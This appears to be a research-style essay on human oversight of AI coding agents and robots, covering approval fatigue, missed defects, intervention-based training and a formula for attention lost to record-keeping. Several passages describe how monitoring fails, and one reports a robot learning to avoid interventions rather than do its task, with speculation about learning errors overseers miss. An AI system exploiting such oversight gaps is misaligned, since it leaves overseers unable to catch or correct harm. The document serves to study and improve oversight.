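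Many users already avoid permission requests. Anthropic reports that 62 percent had either turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which are text commands that control a computer. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code act without approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9 percent of steps compared with 5 percent for new users. Some of them may have switched from approving actions in advance to watching for trouble, and a recording duty would probably interfere more with watching than with approving.

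The companies are now removing most of the requests. Anthropic made its automatic check the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. In OpenAI's sample, the AI reviewer reduced interruptions from 720 to three. If every request had required a 15-second explanation, a user would have spent three hours on them before the change and 45 seconds afterwards. Requiring explanations may therefore become practical once agents ask only about doubtful cases, even though it would have been unreasonable when they asked about everything.

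### Checking the agent's work

A developer can read an agent's request carefully and still be unable to judge it. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives this example in an analysis of 290 reports of agents harming users' files. Problems with user review contributed to the harm in 105 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do, so a few involved both.

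According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests show only a single-line command, while plans and side-by-side comparisons of old and new files give people much more to judge. This may be one reason Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of permission requests. Users can also reject a safe plan because they would rather do the job another way, so the two rates can't be used to compare how well people spot danger in plans and in permission requests.

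Checking finished work is demanding too. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 59 percent of developers found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written, and 58 percent said the same of tracking changes across files, sessions or agents. Yet 83 percent said agents reduced their workload. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely.

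*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find an agent's mistakes. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it contained a mistake that made the supplied tests fail, and in the remaining two it contained a defect that the tests didn't catch. In one task, for example, the program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from the customer's bill.

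The participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects that had a usable result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left the defect in place, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had usually done some checking beyond the compulsory tests, but often it couldn't have revealed the problem. In 23 cases they made only a general check, such as running the supplied example again. In 35 cases their checks produced evidence of the defect, but they misread it in five of those. Testing a bill with a charge and an equal refund, for example, would have revealed one defect because the total wasn't zero.

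People who fixed a hidden defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone on the repair itself. They also spent a larger share of the task without typing, 62 percent compared with 43 percent. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that they may have been reading or thinking. If so, an employer might mistake a pause in typing for time to fill in a form, when the developer is doing the most important part of the checking.

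The tasks were short and the defects varied a lot in difficulty. People fixed one defect 75 percent of the time and another only 8 percent, so the overall rate is a poor guide to how many mistakes developers miss at work. But the experiment shows that people can miss a lot even when they have no stream of approval requests or logging duty during the task.

### Several agents and too many alerts

Supervising several agents makes it harder to follow any one of them. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks were more likely to say they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand. The same was true of those who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding. Both correlations were weak (0.24 and 0.22), and a survey can't establish which came first, since developers who don't understand the code may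 find all supervision more tiring.

There is little other direct evidence on people supervising several AI agents. In the experiment with simulated heating systems, people were slow to notice a second failure while they were dealing with the first. If the same is true with AI agents, filling in a form about one agent's failure would delay the developer's return to the others. Agents on a shared project may also fail together, for example when one changes a file that the others depend on.

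Security analysts have done a similar job for much longer, reviewing alerts from software that monitors a whole network. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a 2023 survey by a security company in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, couldn't deal with 67 percent of them and reported that 83 percent were false alarms. A vendor of alert software has an interest in such figures, but they give an idea of the scale. If a team spent 30 seconds writing a note about each of the roughly 1,480 alerts it did deal with, the notes would take more than 12 hours a day.

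Conklin and colleagues describe a sailor on a submarine who also watches the vessel's cybersecurity display. Some alerts need repairs that the crew can't make at sea, and others never clear, so the sailor learns to ignore the display. They propose sending fewer minor alerts when the submarine's data suggest that the crew is busy, for example when it is near the surface or surrounded by other vessels. The system would save every case it handled alone so that someone could audit it later. They haven't tested the idea, but it would let the sailor keep watch during busy periods and leave the record until things are quieter. They acknowledge that hiding alerts from busy people may teach them to accept whatever the system decides.

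### The missing comparison

The studies differ in what they can show about a supervisor's misses.

| Study | People | Burden studied | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 testers | Approval requests | Refusals of one dangerous command |
| Yan | 113 non-developers | Approval requests | Unwanted actions blocked |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Difficult checking | Hidden defects fixed |
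| Wu and colleagues | 203 developers | Requests and difficult checking | Developers' own ratings and habits |
| Dhanorkar and colleagues | 17 developers | Mainly difficult checking | Developers' accounts of their work |

None of these studies compared people who had to keep a record with people who didn't. Dissanayake and colleagues weren't testing the effect of record-keeping, but their participants all filled in a workload questionnaire and two other ratings after each task. Because everyone did this, and only after finishing the task, the experiment can't show whether the ratings made anyone miss a defect.

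The study does show that some ratings are more informative than others. Participants' confidence was almost the same whether or not they had fixed the hidden defect, so an employer would learn very little about the quality of supervision from confidence ratings. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, averaging 4.14 out of 5 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. These ratings worked mainly for comparing one person's tasks with each other, so a developer who always gives a 5 isn't necessarily more thorough than one who usually gives a 3.

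Labelling the cause of a failed session can take a long time. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, created a 38-field form for recording how an agent's run went wrong, and had an AI model complete it for 95 failed runs by groups of agents. Half of the errors occurred in the first 18 percent of the run, and the median gap between an error and the visible failure was 67 percent of the run. A supervisor who labels the cause as soon as the failure appears would probably describe the symptom, because finding the original error means going back through most of the transcript.

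Even people who label transcripts afterwards may mark an error too late in the run. In 37 of 88 runs, the AI model placed the original error before the step that human labellers had marked as decisive. These labels don't always conflict, because the humans were looking for the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, and the AI model's labels could also be wrong. But someone else, or a model, can label the saved transcript after the session, so there is little reason to ask a developer to do it while agents are running.

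The tool can record simpler things itself. Shukla and colleagues' experimental agent, Hedwig, saves the developer's approvals, refusals and corrections as they happen. This takes none of the developer's attention, but the system can't always infer why the developer refused something, so the reason may be the one detail worth asking for.

Writing or reading incident notes may not make developers more careful. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70 percent of developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem with agents approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after allowing for how much and how long people had used agents. Developers who take more risks may also see more incidents, so this doesn't mean that incident notes cause carelessness. The notes can help engineers repair the agent, but they are a poor substitute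 for making dangerous requests easier to recognise.

### Would a written reason improve the decision?

An employer could require a sentence of explanation before every approval or refusal. The best argument for this comes from the people who missed hidden defects after doing only general checks. A question such as "What could go wrong here, and how did you check?" might have made them notice that they hadn't tested a refund. Dissanayake and colleagues cite research on getting people to think more deliberately before or while AI helps them, to keep them from accepting wrong answers too readily. Writing a reason could have a similar effect, particularly if the developer expects someone to read it.

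A refusal can also be more useful when it includes a reason. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that agents distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If a developer refuses to let an agent delete a folder, the agent might try to empty it instead. The developer could add a few words, such as "keep all the invoices", to tell the agent what to protect.

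People who have to give reasons dozens of times a day will probably come to treat them as a formality. Someone who approves 97 percent of requests can paste "routine command" into the box almost as quickly as they can click a button, or ask the agent to write the explanation. Some of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants had already handed part of the checking to the agent. A developer who did the same with reasons would produce a fuller record without thinking any harder about the requests.

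Making each request slower could also lead more people to turn the requests off. That would be worse than a careless click if nothing else checked the agent's actions. An employer could prevent this by locking the settings, but developers would then have even more reason to write something quick and meaningless.

Requiring reasons only for refusals would save time. At the 3 percent refusal rate that Anthropic reports, 720 requests would require about 22 explanations instead of 720. But it would also make approval easier than refusal, much as a review form that asks for a category only for unsafe images makes it easier to call an image safe. A developer facing a deadline might approve a doubtful request to avoid writing the explanation. Making the reason optional, or letting developers give it after the refusal has taken effect, would reduce that incentive but produce fewer reasons.

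Writing a reason for a decision doesn't give the overseer information that the agent's request leaves out. If an agent asks to run setup.py and the developer can't tell what the script does, the developer's explanation will be a guess. A list of the files that the command would change might improve the decision more and take less of the developer's time.

Requiring developers to write a reason seems most likely to help when requests are rare, the action is hard to undo and the developer has enough information to answer a specific question. A good time to ask is when they approve a plan, because the agent hasn't started yet and developers already read plans critically. For routine commands, writing a reason would probably become a formality within a day or two. Anthropic's experiment could test this by having half of the testers write a sentence before each decision and also counting how many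 safe commands the testers refused.

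## What changes when the overseer's own decisions are the training data?

Suppose a delivery robot drifts towards the road, and its overseer steers it back to the middle of the pavement. The system saves the video and the overseer's steering, and engineers use both to train the robot. The overseer has prevented an accident and recorded it without looking down at a form. However, this method also puts the overseer's mistakes into the training data, and a robot that requests corrections can interrupt the overseer's monitoring much as a form does.

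Roboticists call training on an overseer's corrections interactive imitation learning. The robot starts by copying human demonstrations. It then attempts the task while a person watches and corrects it or takes over. The system adds these corrections to the training set and retrains the robot's policy (the program that chooses its next action), and the robot tries again. Demonstrations alone aren't enough because a robot that strays slightly from the demonstrated path gets into situations the demonstrator never faced, and its errors build up.

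### Steering a car that doesn't respond

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger, the best-known early version of this loop, with demonstrations on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. The learner plays, and an expert labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. The training set therefore includes situations caused by the learner's mistakes.

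In Super Mario Bros. the expert was a planning program, which can label every frame, but this is much harder for a person, who gets tired. In DAgger's simplest form, the expert turns a steering wheel that has no effect on the car. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that people rely on feedback from a vehicle to steer it well. DAgger can also make a weighted random choice at every step between following the expert and following the learner, but then the steering seems to lag and people change how they drive. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (2016) describes this kind of labelling as "prone to mislabeling". It is also poor for safety, since the expert has to label constantly but can't reliably prevent a crash.

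HG-DAgger, short for human-gated DAgger, lets the expert decide when to take over. The expert does so when the car gets into trouble and keeps full control until handing it back, and the system records the expert's actions only during that time. In a simulation where the car had to weave between stationary cars, policies trained this way improved faster and more steadily than those trained with DAgger. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent steering lag spoiled DAgger's later labels, but they didn't test this separately. They also warn that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where a person can't quickly recognise danger and react to it.

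### Letting the robot ask for help

A person using HG-DAgger has to watch all the time, which becomes impractical with a fleet of robots. Later methods let the robot's software decide when to request help, but each request interrupts whatever the person is doing. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, express the burden on the supervisor as:

burden = L × C + D

The burden on the overseer is C × L + D, where C is the number of switches between human and robot control, L is the time one switch takes, and D is the time spent correcting the robot. Someone who takes over ten times for two actions each makes 20 switches, while someone who takes over twice for ten actions each makes four. If a switch takes as long as five actions, the burden equals the time of 120 actions in the first case and 40 in the second, although both people make 20 corrections. L includes the resumption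 lag, so frequent short requests multiply that delay.

LazyDAgger returns control to the robot only when its proposed action closely matches the person's, so takeovers are fewer and longer. In simulations, it needed about 60 percent fewer switches than SafeDAgger, an earlier method, though the supervisor was a program rather than a person.

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, then tested several methods with human supervisors. Their new method asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar or the robot seems likely to fail, and the supervisor sets a target for how often it asks. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots that had to place a ring over a peg. With the three methods in which the robots asked for help, people played a card-matching game until a chime sounded, while with HG-DAgger they only watched the robots and decided when to take over.

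| Method | Who starts a takeover | Takeovers | Tasks the robots completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | The person | 10.6 | 5.1 | No card game |
| SafeDAgger | The robot | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | The robot | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | The robot | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed more tasks than they did under continuous human watching, even though people were also playing cards. People found HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger more demanding and frustrating than the other two methods. But these results don't show that a second task is harmless, because nobody used the same method both with and without the card game. The robots could also wait when they needed help, which they did for an average of 26 of the 350 time steps with ThriftyDAgger, while a car in moving traffic can't always wait.

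### Four hours of Pong

An overseer can also produce training data just by blocking actions. In Saunders, Sastry and colleagues' *Trial without Error* (2017), a person watched an AI agent learn to play Atari games, which were slowed down so the person could keep up. The person blocked any action that would cause a catastrophe, such as moving the paddle into a forbidden zone in Pong. The system saved every action, labelled as blocked or allowed. After about four hours, the researchers trained a second program, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions, and it took over from the person.

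The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, but the labelling took a lot of human time. Saunders and colleagues calculate this time by multiplying the seconds needed per observation by the number of observations per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes needed. For Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days. They estimate that Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, would take at least a year.

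As an agent improves, a person has to watch longer to collect each useful label and is more likely to miss it. One proposed remedy is to use agents that seek out catastrophes early in training. This would save labelling time but seems a bad idea outside a game or simulation.

In a third game, Road Runner, the first Blocker failed after the agent found a way of dying that the Blocker didn't detect. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker. Deaths fell from about one in 500 frames to one in 10,000. Some of the mistakes may have been harmless actions the overseer had blocked, rather than dangerous ones let through, so the improvement can't be attributed to correcting missed dangers alone. But it shows how much a few errors in an overseer's decisions can matter, even when two of the researchers did the overseeing.

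### From one robot to a fleet

By 2026, researchers were combining human corrections with much larger amounts of the robots' own experience. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one shared policy on 16 two-armed robots doing jobs such as restocking groceries and making tea. The policy learned from people's interventions and from whether each attempt succeeded, and reached an average success rate of 95 percent. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a system for up to 96 robots that starts from expert demonstrations, then improves using only the robots' own actions and a record of success or failure.

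Judging a whole attempt by its outcome makes the training data depend less on whether an overseer was looking at a particular moment. But the outcome may not reflect a near miss. If a robot swings a full kettle past someone's face and then makes good tea, the attempt counts as a success unless the definition of success also covers safety.

*UniIntervene++* (2026) has a trained program decide when to intervene, what correction to make and when to return control. A person can still take over as a safety backstop. This should interrupt the person less often, but they still have to watch for problems the program misses, which may be rare and hard to see.

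### When doing nothing counts as approval

HG-DAgger discards the periods when nobody intervenes, and these can make up most of the data. In *Robots that Collaborate* (2026), people corrected the robot for 7.8 to 12.5 percent of each correction run, depending on the task. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) also uses the periods without intervention. It labels the last few steps before a takeover as bad and the earlier ones as good enough, and treats the person's actions as examples to copy. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) also learns from the absence of an intervention.

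The extra labels can help. A small model car trained by Spencer and colleagues learned to take a corner without hitting anything. Its steering was about 40 percent less jerky than with HG-DAgger, which had learned mostly from sudden recoveries. But the method assumes that the expert takes over as soon as the robot's behaviour stops being good enough. If the overseer is looking at something else and doesn't take over, the system records the error as acceptable.

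Suppose the delivery robot makes 100 errors in a week. In 80 of them it gets stuck or bumps into something, which is easy to notice. In the other 20 it passes too close to a pedestrian without slowing down. One overseer only watches, and another also has to fill in forms.

| | Corrected | Recorded as acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors, watching only | 78 | 2 |
| Close passes, watching only | 6 | 14 |
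| Obvious errors, with forms | 66 | 14 |
| Close passes, with forms | 3 | 17 |

The overseers' hit rates are 84 and 69 percent. The missed errors are scattered among thousands of ordinary moments, so a random check of the "acceptable" data would probably find nothing wrong. But even the overseer without forms let 14 close passes through and corrected only six. A robot trained on these labels could easily learn that passing close to people is fine. A second week of the same supervision wouldn't help, because it would add more labels in roughly the same proportions.

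Suppose retraining then reduces the obvious errors from 80 to eight but leaves the close passes at 20. The overseer without forms now corrects all eight obvious errors and six close passes. Missed errors have fallen only from 16 a week to 14, and the overseer's hit rate is down to 50 percent. Takeovers have fallen from 84 a week to 14, so to an employer who counts only takeovers, the robot would seem to need a sixth of the help it used to, and the missed errors and lower hit rate would not show up.

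Training on interventions can also teach a robot to avoid them without doing its job. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) reports that in a landing task, a robot trained with one such method avoided interventions by staying away from the ground. A robot could plausibly also learn to make only the errors its overseer tends to miss. This wouldn't require any intent to deceive, because training doesn't penalise errors the overseer misses.

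### Late takeovers and patient overseers

An overseer who notices an error late also produces wrong labels. If the robot starts to drift at second 10 and the overseer takes over at second 18, a system that marks the three seconds before a takeover as bad will record the first five seconds of drifting as acceptable.

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, measured the effect of such delays. They trained a simulated humanoid on three equally large sets of corrections, which a program had made with different delays. The humanoid scored about 20 percent lower with the most delayed corrections than with the least delayed. In driving simulations with human overseers, some people didn't react in time and others waited to see whether the car would recover. The researchers had also asked the overseers to tolerate more error as the car improved, so the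 results don't show how often people would be late without that instruction.

On a simulated motorway, cars trained with Spencer and colleagues' method crashed or left the road in every test, compared with 85 percent of tests for HG-DAgger. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the method treating the absence of an intervention as approval, even when the overseer was late to intervene. Treating it as approval doesn't always make the robot worse. At a roundabout, cars trained with the same method crashed or left the road in 30 percent of tests, compared with 36 percent for HG-DAgger.

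The researchers' own method reduced the motorway figure to 34 percent, but it required overseers to rate on a four-point scale how late each takeover had been, which brings back a separate data collection duty. When the researchers replaced these ratings with their own targets for lateness, the figure rose to 58 percent. Overseers can give the ratings after the session, so this duty needn't interrupt their supervision, but they can't rate errors they didn't notice.

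Even an attentive overseer can have different reasons for not intervening. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot in 24 training runs. People tended to take over after the robot's progress had stalled, not when it made a single bad move. When nobody intervened, it may only have meant that the robot still seemed to be making progress, as it would while taking an unsafe shortcut.

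What an intervention means also depends on the overseer's experience. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices relied on clear signs such as the robot stopping, while experienced operators gave it more time to recover on its own. A training set that pools their decisions will contain the same behaviour labelled both as needing intervention and as not needing it. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) notes that interactive imitation learning works well only when the expert intervenes consistently. In one of Spencer and colleagues' simulations, which used a program as the expert instead of a person, the expert's inconsistency limited how good the learner could get.

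Nobody seems to have measured how many critical events overseers miss, and so approve, in a robot's training data, or whether a logging duty makes them miss more. The same problem could arise with software agents. A company that trained a coding agent on approvals like those of Anthropic's testers would label most of the dangerous commands as acceptable.

### Teaching the robot or protecting people

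An overseer who also teaches the system has a reason to let some errors continue. In Spencer and colleagues' driving simulation, the car learned more slowly when the expert intervened too readily, because it encountered too few different situations, and it had too little to learn from when the expert hardly ever intervened. It learned best with an intermediate level of intervention, which isn't necessarily the safest level for people near the car.

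This is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' finding that delay makes corrections less useful, because intervening early in a real error is different from intervening when there is hardly an error. If an overseer grabs the wheel just before the car hits a tree, the car learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the road. Correcting the first clear drift is good for both teaching and safety, but if the overseer corrects every wobble, the car learns less and the overseer gets tired and might then miss something serious.

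ThriftyDAgger's tests suggest that the method that prevents more failures during training does not always teach the robot more. In a ring-placing simulation with one robot, all 83 training attempts succeeded with HG-DAgger, in which a person watches continuously and decides when to take over. With ThriftyDAgger, 10 of 86 failed. But the robot trained with ThriftyDAgger later succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for the robot trained with HG-DAgger. The ThriftyDAgger robot had received more than twice as many corrective actions during training, which may explain the difference. In a block-stacking task, continuous watching again prevented more failures during training, and the robots did about equally well alone afterwards.

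ThriftyDAgger's requests were also more often for training data than for help with a likely failure. In the ring-placing simulation, unfamiliarity triggered requests at 1.15 percent of steps and risk at 0.79 percent. Some of the unfamiliar situations may also have been risky, since the software checks for unfamiliarity first. In the three-robot study, people handled requests in the order they arrived, so a request for training data could delay help for a robot that was about to fail. Hoque and colleagues measured how the requests affected the card game and the robots' output, but not whether anyone missed a danger while providing training data.

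There is less evidence on whether overseers deliberately let an error continue to get a better training example. The overseers in Zhu and colleagues' study sometimes waited, but apparently to see whether the car would recover. Overseers would probably be more tempted to do this if their employer rewarded them for useful corrections, and the consequences would be much worse on a road than in a simulator.

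When Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car, a safety driver monitored the car throughout while another driver taught it by making corrections from a second steering wheel and set of pedals. The stationary cars in its path were simulated, so the driver teaching it could let a mistake go on a little longer without hitting a real car.

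## How should the two jobs be divided, and how can the cost be measured?

Few employers will assign a second person to every system, as HG-DAgger did with its test car, unless they know how many critical events an overseer misses because of data collection duties. They can estimate this roughly from a few timings, then check the estimate by planting test events.

### Estimating the loss

Suppose an overseer looks away from a live system n times an hour to make a record. Each record takes t seconds, and the overseer then takes another s seconds to resume monitoring (the resumption lag). A critical event stays correctable for w seconds, and the correction takes r seconds, so the overseer has w − r seconds to notice the event.

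If an event starts just as the overseer looks away, the overseer can't notice it for t + s seconds. If it starts near the end of that period, the overseer is back in time to correct it. The overseer therefore loses the events that start in the first t + s − (w − r) seconds. Assume that events arrive at random and that an overseer who is watching notices them at once. Then:

share lost = n × [t + s − (w − r)] / 3600

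The 3600 is the number of seconds in an hour. If the bracket is zero or negative, the overseer is always back in time and loses nothing.

Suppose the overseer of a delivery robot makes 30 entries an hour. Each entry takes 12 seconds, and the overseer then needs 1.5 seconds to resume monitoring (the resumption lag). If a critical event can be corrected for only 4 seconds and stopping the robot takes 1.5 seconds, the overseer has 2.5 seconds to notice the event. The overseer will therefore be too late to correct any event that starts in the first 11 seconds of an entry. Over 30 entries, that adds up to 330 seconds, or about 9 percent of the hour.

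The overseer could instead split each entry into six two-second glances and look back at the video after each one. That makes 180 interruptions an hour, but the overseer misses only events that start in the first second of each glance, so the loss falls to 5 percent.

US regulators chose the same two figures for devices built into cars. According to FenderBender's *NHTSA Releases Guidelines to Minimize Distracted Driving* (2013), the voluntary guidelines recommend that a task take a driver's eyes off the road for at most 2 seconds at a time and 12 seconds in total. These limits apply to a single task, so a form that met them could still make an overseer miss 5 percent of critical events if it opened 30 times an hour. Typing can take much longer. The U.S. Department of Transportation reported that text messaging took drivers' eyes off the road for an average of 23.3 seconds in total.

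The formula also gives figures for deferred recording and for passive capture, in which the system makes the record without any action by the overseer.

| Arrangement | Look-aways an hour | Seconds each | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole form at once | 30 | 12 | 9.2% |
| Form in two-second glances | 180 | 2 | 5.0% |
| Passive capture, plus a form for one event in ten | 3 | 12 | 0.9% |
| One-touch marks | 30 | 1 | 0% |
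| Passive capture alone, or all recording deferred | 0 | – | 0% |

One-touch marks cost nothing here only if each takes no more than a second. At two seconds each, the loss would be 0.8 percent.

### What the formula leaves out

Splitting the form helps in this example because the resumption lag is shorter than the 2.5 seconds the overseer has to notice an event. With a lag of 3 seconds, splitting would raise the loss from 10.4 to 12.5 percent, because the overseer would have to resume the watch six times per entry. *The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym on Learning* reports an experiment with a step-by-step task in which people took 2.1 seconds to resume after short interruptions and 4.2 seconds after long ones. If those lags applied to two-second glances and twelve-second entries, splitting would reduce the loss from 11.4 to 8 percent. After each glance at the form, the overseer also has to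 look back at the system for longer than the lag, or the six glances become one long absence.

The lag grows when the scene keeps moving. Labonté and Vachon (2021), in *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions*, analysed how 110 people tracked five red dots among seven black ones. Sometimes arithmetic problems hid the screen for 5, 15 or 30 seconds while the dots kept moving. All the dots then reappeared in black, and people had to pick out the original five. The longer the interruption, the more slowly they started and the fewer dots they got right. After 30 seconds they identified 2.5 of the five on average, barely more than the 2.1 expected from guessing. An overseer should do better than this because a pedestrian is still recognisable after an interruption, except when the danger depends on what someone was doing before.

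Critical events may also cluster around entries. If a fifth of them start within 11 seconds of a form opening, because the event and the entry both follow the same odd behaviour, the overseer misses all of those and about 9 percent of the rest. That is about 27 percent of all critical events, three times the original estimate. An employer can check for clustering by comparing the times of past incidents with the times of the entries.

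The formula gives the share of events the overseer would otherwise have caught but now misses. An overseer with a 90 percent hit rate who loses 9 percent of those hits ends up at about 82 percent. The formula covers only the time spent looking away and resuming, so it leaves out any benefit from a duty that keeps a bored overseer alert and any harm from having to remember details. Students who had to keep a story in mind had a word detection rate about four percentage points lower, which is close to the loss from filling in the form in glances. The estimate of zero loss for deferred recording is therefore realistic only if overseers can work from a replay instead of from memory.

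### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A second person | Another wage | Each person relies on the other to watch |
| Passive capture | Sensors, storage and software | The log lacks the overseer's reasons |
| One-touch marks with later replay | Time spent on the footage | Nobody reviews what the overseer didn't mark |
| Scheduled pauses | Time when the system isn't working | The overseer forgets details before the pause |
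| Rotation | Enough trained people to take turns | The next overseer doesn't know what has been going on |

Passive capture should usually come first, though it may help little where people can already postpone their entries, as anaesthetists can. It also can't show that an overseer thought a manoeuvre looked wrong if the overseer didn't intervene.

One-touch marks can fill that gap. Uber's tablet had them, but they were on-screen icons, and the system controlled when they appeared. A button that the overseer can find by touch would be safer. Someone then has to review the footage, and at 30 seconds per mark, an hour with 30 marks adds 15 minutes of review. This is less of a burden than the added time suggests, because the reviewer can pause the video and doesn't have to be the overseer.

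In the robot example, a second person who only keeps the record would have little to do, since 30 entries an hour take six minutes. An office could have one recorder serve several overseers, which Uber couldn't do with a tagger who sat in the car. The bigger risk is that the overseer and the recorder each start to rely on the other to watch for problems.

Psychologists use the term social loafing for people putting less effort into a task when they share it. In two experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the monitoring of an automated system with a partner checked it less and found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone. The two partners' combined results were no better than one person's. The loss disappeared when people expected feedback on their own performance, and pairs then did better than individuals.

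If two people each caught 70 percent of events and their misses were unrelated, they would both miss only 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3) and together catch 91 percent. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, found a gain of this kind. People searched blurred images for a rare letter, either alone or as one of two inspectors who worked in turn. When the inspectors couldn't see each other's results, pairs found 71 percent of the targets, compared with 40 percent for people working alone. These pairs also raised more false alarms, averaging 3.0 per 320 images compared with 1.6.

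In another experiment, the second inspector saw marks that seemed to come from a very reliable colleague, and spent less time searching each image than the first inspector. Pairs still found more than individuals. This suggests that someone reviewing a replay should watch some of the footage before seeing the overseer's marks. A reviewer who jumps from mark to mark will only learn more about events the overseer already noticed.

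Scheduled pauses suit systems that can wait. An AI agent can easily stop between tasks, but a test car has to park. If the robot stopped while its overseer did six minutes of entries each hour, it would lose a tenth of its working time. A slow return to the task would then delay the work but not cause the overseer to miss events, provided the overseer looks around before restarting the robot. The exact moment of the pause may matter less. *Opportune moments for task interruptions* reports that people took between 485 and 639 milliseconds longer than usual to resume, depending on where in the task the interruption came.

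With rotation, three people could cover two robots, each watching for 40 minutes and then recording for 20. At the rate in the example, a 40-minute watch produces 20 entries, which leaves one minute to record each. Rotation takes 50% more people than having each overseer do both jobs.

### How long should a turn last?

European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection, after which they take a ten-minute break or change tasks. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, found no clear evidence for the limit. In their 60-minute simulation, ten-minute breaks after every 20 minutes didn't improve detection but did reduce distress. So an employer may have to justify short turns by the overseers' comfort as much as by their accuracy. It's unclear whether a break spent filling in forms would reduce distress as much.

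*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-month field study at an international airport, where 22 screeners were allowed to work for up to 60 minutes at a time while 19 others kept to the 20-minute rule. The first group's hit rate stayed stable during a session when they inspected bags at a low or average rate, but at a high rate they sped up as the session went on and missed more. They could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes, so the result may not apply to people who have to stay for the full hour.

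Evidence from other jobs is mixed. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* calls the research on how long people should work without a break apparently contradictory. According to *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, people who read mammograms mostly got better with time on task. One likely reason is that they can look at each image for as long as they want.

Mathematical models of reviewer fatigue can't settle the question, because they depend on an assumption about how quickly people tire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a person who reviews an AI agent's actions and makes no mistakes up to a fixed number of reviews. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action drops by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20 percent. If the fixed number is 25, the reviewer reaches the minimum at the 65th review.

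In a simulation with 125 actions and that capacity, 57 percent of the dangerous actions went ahead when the reviewer had to check everything, compared with 42 percent when the reviewer checked only 64 percent of the actions. Turan says this result follows from the assumed curve, not from observing real reviewers. It isn't a reason for an employer to set a limit of 25 approvals, but an employer could use planted test events to measure the curve for its own staff.

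### Weapons that aren't in the bag

Airports have long used planted test events. Their software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1 to 4 percent of bags. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, the screener inspects the bag's X-ray again with the planted image removed.

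In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners over four years to find out how many images it takes to tell good screeners from weaker ones. Reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck. In the first six months, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. A reliability of 0.8, the recommended minimum when a score has consequences for the person, took 159 images.

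By the last six months, it took 189 images to reach 0.7. The average hit rate had risen, and when it got close to 90 percent, good screeners had little room to stand out. The screeners may have become more skilled or come to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when this happens.

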